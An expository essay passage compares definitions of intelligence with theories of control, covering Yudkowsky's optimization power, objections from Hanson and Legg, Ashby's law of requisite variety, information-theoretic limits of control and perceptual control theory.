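Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits corresponds to an outcome among about the best one in a million. A robot that leaves half the rooms dirty scores close to zero bits, because most possible states are at least that good.

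A single outcome can score highly through luck, though. Someone who picks the winning ticket out of 14 million has reached an outcome that scores nearly 24 bits without steering anything. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, addresses this by giving an action the average score of all the outcomes it might lead to. Picking a ticket at random then scores about two millionths of a bit.

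The measure also requires knowing what the agent prefers. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky's first post that you can explain any behaviour as optimization if you may assume any preferences you like. For example, you could explain a jumbled sequence of 30 coin flips by saying that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that a claim about preferences has to shorten your description of what happens. Saying that a mind wanted those 30 results takes as long as listing them, so it doesn't shorten the description. "Deep Blue wants to win at chess" does, because it is short and predicts the outcomes of many games.

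A commenter on that post noticed a gap in the inference from a rare outcome to an optimizer. The score measures how rare the outcome would be without an optimizer, but you also need to know how likely it would be with one. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, even though an outcome that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

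### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power. If only the result counts, trying every possibility is usually the best method, as the commenter Tim Tyler observed in 2008. Another commenter objected that, if intelligence were optimization power, cutting off a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that intelligence is how efficiently he uses his available time, computation, senses and limbs. Natural selection has plenty of optimization power but has been very wasteful. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) puts its resources at 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments, and Yudkowsky expects that human engineers with the same resources would have produced overwhelmingly better designs.

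Intelligence must also work across domains, meaning different kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

On this definition, intelligence and control are closely related but different. Optimization power resembles control in the engineer's sense, since both concern bringing about a chosen outcome. Intelligence depends on the resources an agent uses to do so and on how many kinds of problem it can handle. A wasteful process could therefore control a great deal while having little intelligence. Hanson immediately asked how intelligence in this sense differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. The answer depends heavily on whether anyone can define "efficient" precisely.

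### What Yudkowsky wants from a definition

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* lists the criteria behind this proposal and illustrates several of them with the history of flight. A definition should separate function from form. Yudkowsky thinks the Turing test, which a machine passes by being indistinguishable from a human in conversation, fails to do this. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing that doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should also be quantitative, as the concept of lift is, so that designers can tell how close they are to flight. And it should not be specific to humans. The Wright brothers would have learned little from a "Fly-Q" test that compared their machine with the average pigeon and gave marks for wingspan.

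Two more criteria concern preferences. Yudkowsky wants to compare agents that want different things, so he can't score them by the average utility they achieve. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and it has no natural unit or zero point. You can add 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them by 5, without changing its choices. He also wants an observer to be able to recognize intelligence without assuming in advance what the agent wants.

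The remaining criteria tie the definition to impressive achievements. The definition should credit creative shortcuts, such as snatching the opponent's queen off the chessboard. It should give a very high score to anything that could surround its star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and a low score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

Yudkowsky also wanted an operational test, but gave it up because it conflicts with allowing creative shortcuts and with comparing agents that have different preferences. Nobody can list every possible outcome of a real-world problem, or therefore calculate the optimization power applied to it. He regards the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, which is also how Legg and Hutter defend theirs. Chen's requirement that researchers be able to test a definition with reasonable resources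 counts against both measures. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that the size of the target doesn't correspond very directly to most things historians can observe, and that his definition might not suit the study of how fast AI could improve itself.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, whose own definition had appeared the year before, objected that a small target isn't necessarily hard to hit. If a large space slopes smoothly towards the best point, a very simple program can find that point by following the slope. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of looking for the point closest to zero. Enlarging the space can raise the score without limit, without making the problem any harder.

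A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby made the same objection with a string of bits. The task is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, out of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$. The score is therefore

$$-\log_2 \frac{2}{2^{10{,}000{,}000}} = 9{,}999{,}999 \text{ bits},$$

although a few lines of code will do the job. Toby compared this with producing ten million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings satisfy that goal, so it scores lower, yet it seems much harder. If $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of the possible files were nice songs, for instance, finding one would be worth 9,000,000 bits.

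Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because people see the pattern at once and can imagine the short program that produces it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each had passed would find the uniform string harder than the song. As another commenter pointed out, this assumes that the test gives only a pass or fail. If it gave the number of matching neighbouring bits, a simple program could correct the string step by step in about ten million tries, while the song would remain difficult. The difficulty of hitting a target therefore depends on the feedback available as well as the target's size.

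Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He distinguished between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Deep Blue still had to steer every game, so its opponent, Garry Kasparov, is more fairly compared with Deep Blue than with the programmers. Legg was unpersuaded, because Yudkowsky had introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score.

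Legg seems right that the number of bits cannot measure how intelligent a mind is. Yudkowsky's full definition does not count the program that prints ten million zeros as intelligent, because the program can't do anything else. But then the definition depends mostly on breadth and efficiency, and the formula for optimization power includes neither.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky initially suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this "makes little sense" and recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. A bakery's output, for example, depends on its flour, ovens and labour. A second oven might greatly increase production if the bakers are waiting for the first, but add nothing if they are already working as fast as they can. Dividing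 loaves by total resources doesn't show this, while a production function shows how much each input contributes given the others. For minds, the inputs might include time, memory and processing speed. Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which inputs or features count as the system's intelligence.

Yudkowsky agreed that division was naive, and gave an example that supports Hanson. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but the second hits a target about a trillion times smaller and is probably much better designed. A mind that guessed blindly would need twice as many guesses for each extra bit, so doubling its budget would take it only from 40 bits to 41.

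He also saw problems with production functions, which work best when units of an input or output are interchangeable, like sacks of flour. Much of what a mind produces is unique, such as an essay or a hypothesis, and a second copy adds almost nothing. Economists can compare different goods by their market prices, but people set those prices, and if a society's investors are stupid, its prices will be poor measures of value. Market prices are also no help in measuring the intelligence of the whole economy. An observer can't simply adopt the mind's own valuations either. If a mind values a unit of memory twice as highly as a unit of processing, memory may be that useful, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

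Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of agents have no ranking. One agent would be more intelligent than another if it did better with the same resources. That ranks human engineers above natural selection, but it doesn't rank two agents if each does better at a different level of resources. Legg and Veness later found such a case when MC-AIXI beat their other agents only in the longer runs. If intelligence is only a partial ordering, such a pair can't be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence and control are identical, because neither agent is more intelligent than the other.

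### Which outcomes to count

The ten-room example counts every state of the building equally. Suppose instead that rooms nobody cleans are dirty three-quarters of the time. The probability of finding all ten clean is then one in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million, and a perfectly clean building is worth 20 bits instead of 10. If the owner instead distinguishes three levels of cleanliness and counts every state equally, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states and a perfect result is worth 15.8 bits, although the robot does the same work in every case.

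*Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this choice explicit by starting with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimization power is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests choosing a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and measuring how much better or worse other agents perform.

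Both methods require someone to decide what would have happened without the optimizer. For a thermostat, you can imagine the room with the furnace off. For a chess player, the default could be random legal moves or the moves of an average club player. A win would be worth far fewer bits under the second default. One commenter on the review argued that choosing the default is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A sensible default would reflect this, but to construct it you must already know which tasks are hard. The probabilities describe what you would expect if the optimizer weren't there, which can differ from what you actually expect. This answers the worry that someone who understood a machine completely would never be surprised by it, and so would never see any optimization.

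The default matters less here than the reference machine does for Legg and Hutter's score, at least within a single task. If two robots have the same owner and one leaves the building in a better state, no choice of default can give the other more bits, because every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. But the default changes the size of the gap, so it can change which agent has the higher total score across several tasks.

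Agents with different preferences are harder to compare. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is for a certain coin not to land heads on its next toss. Its score can never be much above one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The maximum score depends on how demanding the agent's preferences are, so a brilliant agent with easily satisfied preferences will score lower than a mediocre one with demanding preferences. The measure therefore fails one of Yudkowsky's own criteria. Giving every agent the same wide range of goals would help, but someone would then have to choose the goals and their weights, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

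The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes is worth 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for the size of these differences, gives the same answer when you rescale the utilities, and does not depend too much on how bad the worst outcome is. It does not find one. Later that year, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, stated their requirements formally and proved that no measure can meet them all.

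### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Its online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides intelligence into prediction and steering, without counting bits of optimization. The stock market predicts share prices, for example, while the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. Intelligent systems can have as little in common inside as a rocket engine and a hamster's muscles.

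Prediction is relatively easy to score, because you can compare what a system expected with what happened, but the scoring rule needs some care. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and its reward is the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true. If it reports 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, its average reward is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ (the supplement's figure of 0.64 leaves out the second term). If it reports 100% for blue, its average reward is 0.8, so it learns to exaggerate under this rule.

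The remedy is to reward the logarithm of the probability instead. With base-2 logarithms, someone who believes 80% scores −0.72 on average by reporting 80%, compared with −0.76 for reporting 70% and −0.79 for reporting 90%. Reporting 100% risks an infinite penalty. Some other rules also make honesty the best policy, but the logarithm has the further advantage that the total score is the same however you divide up the questions, such as asking about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately. Developers use this rule to train AI systems to make predictions.

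Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because they correct their predictions against the same reality. Whatever its design, a good model of a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, and never plaid. This seems right for events a mind observes, but is less clear for the consequences of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter's AIXI with a dogmatic prior can predict everything it sees and still believe forever that it would lose all reward if it changed its behaviour.

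Logarithmic scoring is also objective only for one question at a time. One forecaster may be better at weather and another at elections, and the scoring rule doesn't determine how much each subject should count. An overall score for prediction needs weights for different subjects, much as Legg and Hutter's score needs weights for different environments.

Steering has an additional free parameter, the destination. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war are trying to bring about opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many of the skills are the same whatever the destination. You can teach someone to drive, for example, without knowing where they will want to go. But while more data and computing power tend to correct an AI's prediction errors, nothing similar corrects its destination. This is why they worry that an AI could become more and more capable while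 pursuing something its makers never wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that trying to make AI safer by building one that only predicts would not work, because predicting well requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next involves pursuing a goal. Steering also depends on prediction, since choosing a route requires some idea of where each road leads. Prediction and steering are different kinds of work, but a real system need not have a separate part for each.

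### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their rough summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were probably sour. Suppose a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee and the fox refuses. He should either have paid the rabbit or not have wasted energy jumping.

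The theorem proves less than this summary suggests. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, it concerns an agent that chooses between probabilistic mixtures of options, such as a 30% chance of tea and a 70% chance of coffee. If the agent's choices satisfy certain rationality conditions, it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The probabilities are already part of the options, so the theorem gives the agent a utility function but does not show that it must have beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to "other results of its kind". One of these, Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, fits the summary better because it derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, although it needs stronger assumptions.

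The link with inefficiency requires a separate argument, which is convincing for circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. The argument is weaker for the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of options. A person who can't decide which of two careers is better may lose nothing, provided they never swap either one for something they consider worse.

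Because the theorem describes only an agent's choices, it can show that the agent chooses as if it were doing two kinds of work, but not that both are going on inside. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by saying that a mind may do the two kinds of work only implicitly.

The theorem best supports their claim about the destination, because it places no restriction on which outcomes have high utility. An agent can satisfy every condition while wanting nothing but paperclips. This shows that such an agent would be consistent, but not how likely AI training is to produce one. The theorem also doesn't provide a score for steering. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for three outcomes describe the same preferences as utilities of 10, 15 and 20, so we can't use the numbers to judge whether Alice steers better than Bob. The 2025 account therefore has a good measure of prediction but lacks a measure of steering,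 which optimization power was supposed to provide.

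## Intelligence as control: the case that they are one thing

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby measured steering in bits half a century before Yudkowsky proposed optimization power, and he used the same unit for thermostats, armies and intelligence tests. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener founded. According to Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Wiener and two colleagues argued in 1943 that a control system behaves purposefully because it steers towards a goal. Chin and colleagues summarize Wiener's later view of control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) adopted Wiener's description of the field as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine".

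That description puts animals and machines under one theory. If a thermostat and a person both reach their goals through feedback, then perhaps "intelligence" is just our name for a large amount of feedback control.

### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, which appeared the same year, Ashby argues that having ideas is easy. A child doodling at random could write $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$. The molecules in a cubic centimetre of air turn left or right as they collide, and if we read their turns as a binary code, Ashby calculates that they spell out the same equation more than 100,000 times a second. Neither the child nor the air is a mathematician, because both produce false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics stops writing the false ones because, for Ashby, she has gained the ability to select. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each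 could be any of 50 signs, there are $50^{13}$, or about $2^{73}$, possible strings, so picking out this one takes about 73 bits of selection.

Intelligence tests work in much the same way. In one of them, an examiner shows a child a model car, a dog and a shoe, covers the dog and asks what is under the cover. The child passes by selecting the right word from all the words she knows. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* extends this to puzzles in general, nearly all of which require selecting one element from a set, and suggests that intellectual power "may be equivalent to 'power of appropriate selection'". Ashby wrote only "may be", and in the other paper he said he had no intention of asking what intelligence really is. People who claim that intelligence and control are one thing can use his argument, but they go further than he did.

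The final step in the argument is that control is also selection. Suppose a regulator (Ashby's word for whatever counteracts disturbances) faces three possible disturbances and has three possible responses. It could follow any of 27 rules, since a rule can pair each disturbance with any response. In Ashby's example, only one of the 27 keeps the outcome on target. Finding that rule takes $\log_2 27$, or about 4.8, bits of selection, and following it means selecting the right response each time. Solving a problem, building a controller and controlling something are therefore all selection, and all can be measured in bits.

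However, the number of bits depends on what the selector is choosing from. Ashby imagines choosing between two plumbers, Brown and Green, which takes one bit. A secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. Nobody would conclude that the secretary's task needed more intelligence, because the directory is alphabetical. Legg's objection to optimization power, that a small target can be easy to hit, also applies to Ashby's measure.

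Selection also needs a set of options. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, divides intelligence into the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and the ability to choose well among the things distinguished. It treats drawing distinctions as creative and notes that Ashby dealt mostly with choosing. Ashby would answer that a random source can supply the options. But this works in his example of the doodling child only because somebody had already chosen the 50 signs the child uses.

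Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could make selections he had not foreseen. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and its goal was to hold all four needles steady at the centre. Whenever they strayed, the machine changed its internal settings at random, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until it found one that kept the needles in place. Ashby had not worked out which combinations would do this.

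Blind search of this kind soon becomes hopeless. With 1,000 components and 100 settings for each, there are $100^{1000}$ combinations. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Both searches end in the same selection of about 6,600 bits. Power of selection, like optimization power, measures the result and leaves out how well the selector searched. Someone who thinks intelligence and control are the same can answer that efficient search is better control of the search itself. That seems fair, but it means the number of bits alone doesn't measure intelligence.

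### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's best-known result is a limit on what any regulator can do. For example, a gust pushes a boat between 1 and 9 metres off course, and the helmsman, after seeing the push, can steer back by 0, 1 or 2 metres. The table shows the boat's final distance from its course, with one possible choice for each gust in bold.

| Push (metres) | Steer back 0 | Steer back 1 | Steer back 2 |
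|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |

The bold choices leave three possible outcomes (1, 4 and 7 metres), and no helmsman can leave fewer. Each response gives a different outcome for every gust, so no number repeats within a column. An outcome therefore appears at most three times in the table, once per column, and at most three gusts can lead to it. Nine gusts must then produce at least three outcomes. In general, with $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, at least $r/c$ outcomes remain.

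Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measures it as a logarithm. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes,

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R ,$$

which for the boat gives $\log_2 9 - \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. This is the law of requisite variety. When the disturbances are fixed, the only way to lower the minimum is to give the regulator more responses. Even then, the minimum may be out of reach. The example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* also has nine rows and three columns, but its letters fall in such a way that the best possible play leaves five outcomes.

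The law concerns how many outcomes remain, and fewer is not always better. A helmsman who always steers as close to the course as he can leaves eight outcomes, while the bold choices leave three, but he ends up closer to the course on average (3.1 metres off instead of 4).

To pick the right response, a regulator also has to know which disturbance has arrived. Ashby concludes that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need to counter every manoeuvre. Being brilliant would help the general only if it let him predict some of the enemy's movements, in which case their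 real variety was smaller than it looked.

The law also gives advocates of identity an answer about dictators. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* puts Hitler's capacity to regulate at "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people often described his control over Germany as total. On this reckoning, the people who obeyed him did the rest of the regulating. Ashby also gives the example of twenty men who may be unable to keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature by adjusting the controls themselves, but can do it by maintaining air conditioners, because the conditioners take their information directly from the rooms. By this count, Stalin had about as much control as anyone else, although his state had a great deal.

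But the problem returns because Ashby distinguishes regulation from control. Suppose a regulator can hold the outcome at any of several targets, whatever the disturbance. Whoever picks the target then has complete control of the outcome, as a dictator with efficient officials does, but picking it may take very little selection. The law of requisite variety therefore ties intelligence more closely to countering disturbances than to getting the outcome one wants.

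Ashby stresses that the law is a theorem about tables and does not depend on experiment. It also covers cases in which the regulator needs to do little. If each outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls to $V_D - \log k - V_R$. A tortoise's shell has this effect because it turns many kinds of blows and bites into the same slight disturbance, without any response from the tortoise. A fencer without armour protects himself by watching his opponent and parrying. Knowing only that both survived would not be enough to tell which of them had needed skill.

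### How much information control needs

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system is in state $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x) .$$

A coin that is equally likely to be heads or tails has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that is certainly heads has none. A controller lowers a system's entropy when it makes the system's state more predictable.

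They compare an open-loop controller, which acts without looking at the system, with a closed-loop controller, which looks first. If $\Delta H$ is the reduction in entropy, then

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C) .$$

The last term is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system's state. Each bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could remove without information about the system.

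Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking leaves its position just as uncertain. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the controller's sensor is right only 90% of the time, each reading carries 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up off 90% of the time, which reduces its entropy by 0.53 bits.

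Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that a controller doesn't always need information. A controller with a button that turns the switch off, whatever its position, can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without observing the switch. Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly, are the opposite case. If every available action at least doubles the uncertainty at each step, the controller has to take in at least one bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing.

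These results support part of the case that intelligence and control are the same thing. Where blind action fails, a controller has to gather information and act on it, and most people would count both as part of intelligence. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to a later version of the proof, connects the proof with the idea that agents are special because they model their environment to bring things about. But the inequality requires only that the controller's state correlate with the system's, which a single sensor can achieve. It does not establish the good regulator theorem's much stronger claim that a regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

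The inequality also limits how much control is possible but doesn't guarantee any. A controller could read the switch perfectly and then flip it at random. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an outcome is the one someone wants. If the owner wants the switch off, a controller that always leaves it on removes the full bit of entropy and fails every time. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. Ashby wrote of "appropriate selection", but neither theorem measures whether a selection is appropriate.

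### Behaviour as the control of perception

Ashby's law limits regulators of every kind. William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, proposed that a person consists of regulators. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that people act to keep their perceptions at preferred values. Marken, who develops this "perceptual control theory", gives the example of drinking tea. The cup gets lighter with each sip, so a drinker who repeated the same effort would soon miss her mouth. Her muscles have to act slightly differently each time to bring the cup to the same place.

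Marken's equations have the same form as those for the car with cruise control. The action is proportional to the gap between a perception and an internal reference value, so a strong enough response keeps the perception close to that value despite disturbances.

Powers proposed a hierarchy of these loops. The lowest ones hold muscles at particular tensions. Loops above them control sensations, then the positions of joints, then movements, then sequences such as walking. Each higher loop acts by changing the reference values of the loops below it, so the loop that controls the wrist does not need a separate instruction for every muscle. Powers suggested about nine levels, and thought that the highest ones control plans, principles and a person's general outlook. If he was right, reasoning and planning are also control loops, and it would be a discovery about the brain that intelligence and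 control are the same thing, as well as a proposal about how to use the words.

The theory also offers a way to find out what someone's goals are. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet, and observed that a card will stop the filings but Romeo will climb a wall to reach her. Perceptual control theorists have turned this into a method called the test for the controlled variable, described in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* (2020). The experimenter guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and checks whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. This partly answers Hanson's complaint about assuming whatever preferences fit the behaviour.

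Most of the evidence comes from tracking tasks. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, asked 20 adults to use a joystick to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down unpredictably. Each person did 15 one-minute runs, another 15 in the same session and a final 15 at least a week later. The researchers used the first block to fit a model to each person. If $C$ and $T$ are the positions of the cursor and the target, and $r$ is the gap the person prefers, the error is

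$$e = r - (C - T) .$$

In each time step $\Delta t$, a sixtieth of a second, the simulated joystick position $o$ changes by

$$\Delta o = (K_o\, e_\tau - K_d\, o)\,\Delta t ,$$

where $e_\tau$ is the error a short reaction time earlier, $K_o$ is the strength of the person's response, and $K_d$ is a damping term that pulls the joystick back towards its neutral position.

The fitted values were consistent over time, with reliability scores between 0.88 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each person's own model also simulated that person's movements better than other people's models did. In earlier work, the preferred gap was often not zero, which suggests that people hold the cursor slightly above or below the target even when told to align the two. That fits Powers's view that people act on internal goals, which can differ from the goal the experimenter had in mind.

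Parker and colleagues also cite two older studies that found correlations of 0.98 between simulated and real movements. One tested five people a year after fitting the models, and the other tested only the experimenter, after five years. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a person and a model that both track a target well will both move the cursor much as the target moves. Their movements will therefore correlate strongly whatever is going on inside the person. Comparing a person's own model with other people's is more informative, although the researchers expected that difference to be small. One systematic review found only 13 studies that simulated tracking data with such models, with 53 participants in all.

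Psychologists have not adopted the theory widely, and its supporters were still calling for a revolution sixty years after it appeared. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, introduce it as a theory from the 1950s that might revitalize the behavioural sciences. They begin with a 2009 paper by Marken, who argued that psychology's "cognitive revolution" had not been a revolution and that the field still needed one. Parts of the theory have spread, though. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2018), which models how people steer vehicles, lists Powers's tracking equation among several it could build on. Other researchers have modelled how people catch a fly ball and how they draw up nurses' work schedules, but it is still unclear how to model the changes people go through in psychotherapy.

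The evidence that intelligence and control are the same thing is therefore weakest for abstract thought, where the claim most needs support. The tracking experiments provide good evidence that people use control loops to move a joystick, but they don't test whether the upper levels of Powers's hierarchy exist. A mathematician looking for a proof may also be closing a gap between what she has and what she wants, but that description fits almost any effort.

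### Adaptive control and the control of energy

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, return to cybernetics but give prediction a larger role. They build on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Poth and colleagues conclude that we should understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, driven by the reduction of uncertainty, in changing environments where information is limited.

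Poth and colleagues object that Legg and Hutter's definition leaves an agent's body and surroundings largely implicit. In their view, an accurate prediction has to carry over from one situation to another, and an organism does this partly by trying out what it has learned on the details of the new situation. It can also change its surroundings to make them easier to predict, for example by wearing a path to a place where it finds food.

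Much depends on what "adaptive" means. On this view, an organism is well adapted if it is likely to survive and reproduce, and an artificial system is well adapted if it is likely to persist and to replicate or spread information. Bacteria might then rank as highly intelligent, which is why Legg and Hutter rejected biological success as a standard. Requiring accurate prediction and transfer between situations reduces this risk, but then intelligent behaviour requires more than control.

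It is also unclear how much control depends on prediction. People can track a regularly repeating target without lagging behind it, and many researchers infer from this that the brain must build predictive models. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simpler explanation. A target's velocity biases where we see it, and ordinary feedback control of that perceived position could make up for the sensorimotor delay.

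The broadest version of the case comes from the 2026 forum essay that defines intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information. Every physical action takes energy, so anything that achieves goals has to direct energy. Under this definition, a system directs energy intelligently when it uses information and feedback to adjust to changing conditions. A plant qualifies to some extent, because it bends towards light, stores sugar and shifts its growth between root and shoot. A battery does not qualify, because it stores energy but does not direct it.

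The essay's full definition also requires a system to preserve or expand its future options. This requirement is meant to exclude fires, which use up their fuel. It also brings the definition close to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. The requirement seems too strong. A parent who spends all her savings on an operation for her child may have found the best way to achieve her goal, even though she has given up most of her other options.

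The essay more usefully separates intrinsic intelligence, the quality of a system's policy, from effective intelligence, the amount of energy and resources the system can steer in practice. If you give a language model memory, internet access and a budget, its intrinsic intelligence may stay about the same while its effective intelligence grows. A person has less effective intelligence on a desert island than in a city. The essay treats autonomy, or how far a system can keep itself running without help, as a third quantity.

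This distinction accounts for Stalin, who had an enormous amount of effective intelligence and perhaps an ordinary amount of intrinsic intelligence. But it saves the identity claim by splitting it into two claims, that intrinsic intelligence is skill at control and that effective intelligence is close to power. An advocate can say that intelligence is control in both senses, but the more skilled of two agents may have less power, so there is no single quantity that both words refer to.

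### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues start from control, which they define as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. That sounds a lot like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but the two differ in several ways.

| | Legg and Hutter on intelligence | Chin and colleagues on control |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal | The environment, through reward | Whoever is in control |
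| Which goals count | Any that a computable environment can reward | Attainable ones that would not come about anyway |
| What counts as success | High expected reward | Reliable achievement |
| Range of environments | All computable ones, with more weight on simple ones | No required range |

The difference over which goals count has little effect on comparisons between agents. Legg and Hutter include environments where no agent can earn any reward, but these add zero to every score. They also include environments that give full reward whatever the agent does, and these add the same amount to every score. So under their definition too, impossible goals and guaranteed ones don't affect which agent ranks higher.

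Intelligence and control differ more in whether they require reliability. An agent that always earns 0.5 has the same expected reward as one that earns 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss. Chin and colleagues let the context determine how reliable control must be, such as 95% uptime for a piece of equipment, but they rule out success by chance alone. The coin-toss agent could therefore be as intelligent as the steady one on Legg and Hutter's measure without controlling its reward.

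The definition of control doesn't require breadth. A shopkeeper who sets sensible goals for her shop and meets them is in control of it, even if she would do badly in any other trade. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a person or group and to a level, so she can control her stock without controlling her rent. Her success would add little to her score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because one shop is a tiny part of the range of environments they consider. A brilliant prisoner is the opposite case. Her universal intelligence depends on how she would do across all those environments, so being in a cell does not lower it, but it does prevent her from achieving most of what she wants.

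The prisoner example also shows a weakness in the definition of control. She could decide that all she wants is to read every book in the prison library, which is attainable, takes effort and is within her power. Under the definition, she would then be in control, but few people would say she had as much control as before her arrest. The definition seems to need a measure of how many different goals a person could have reached, which would bring back a form of breadth.

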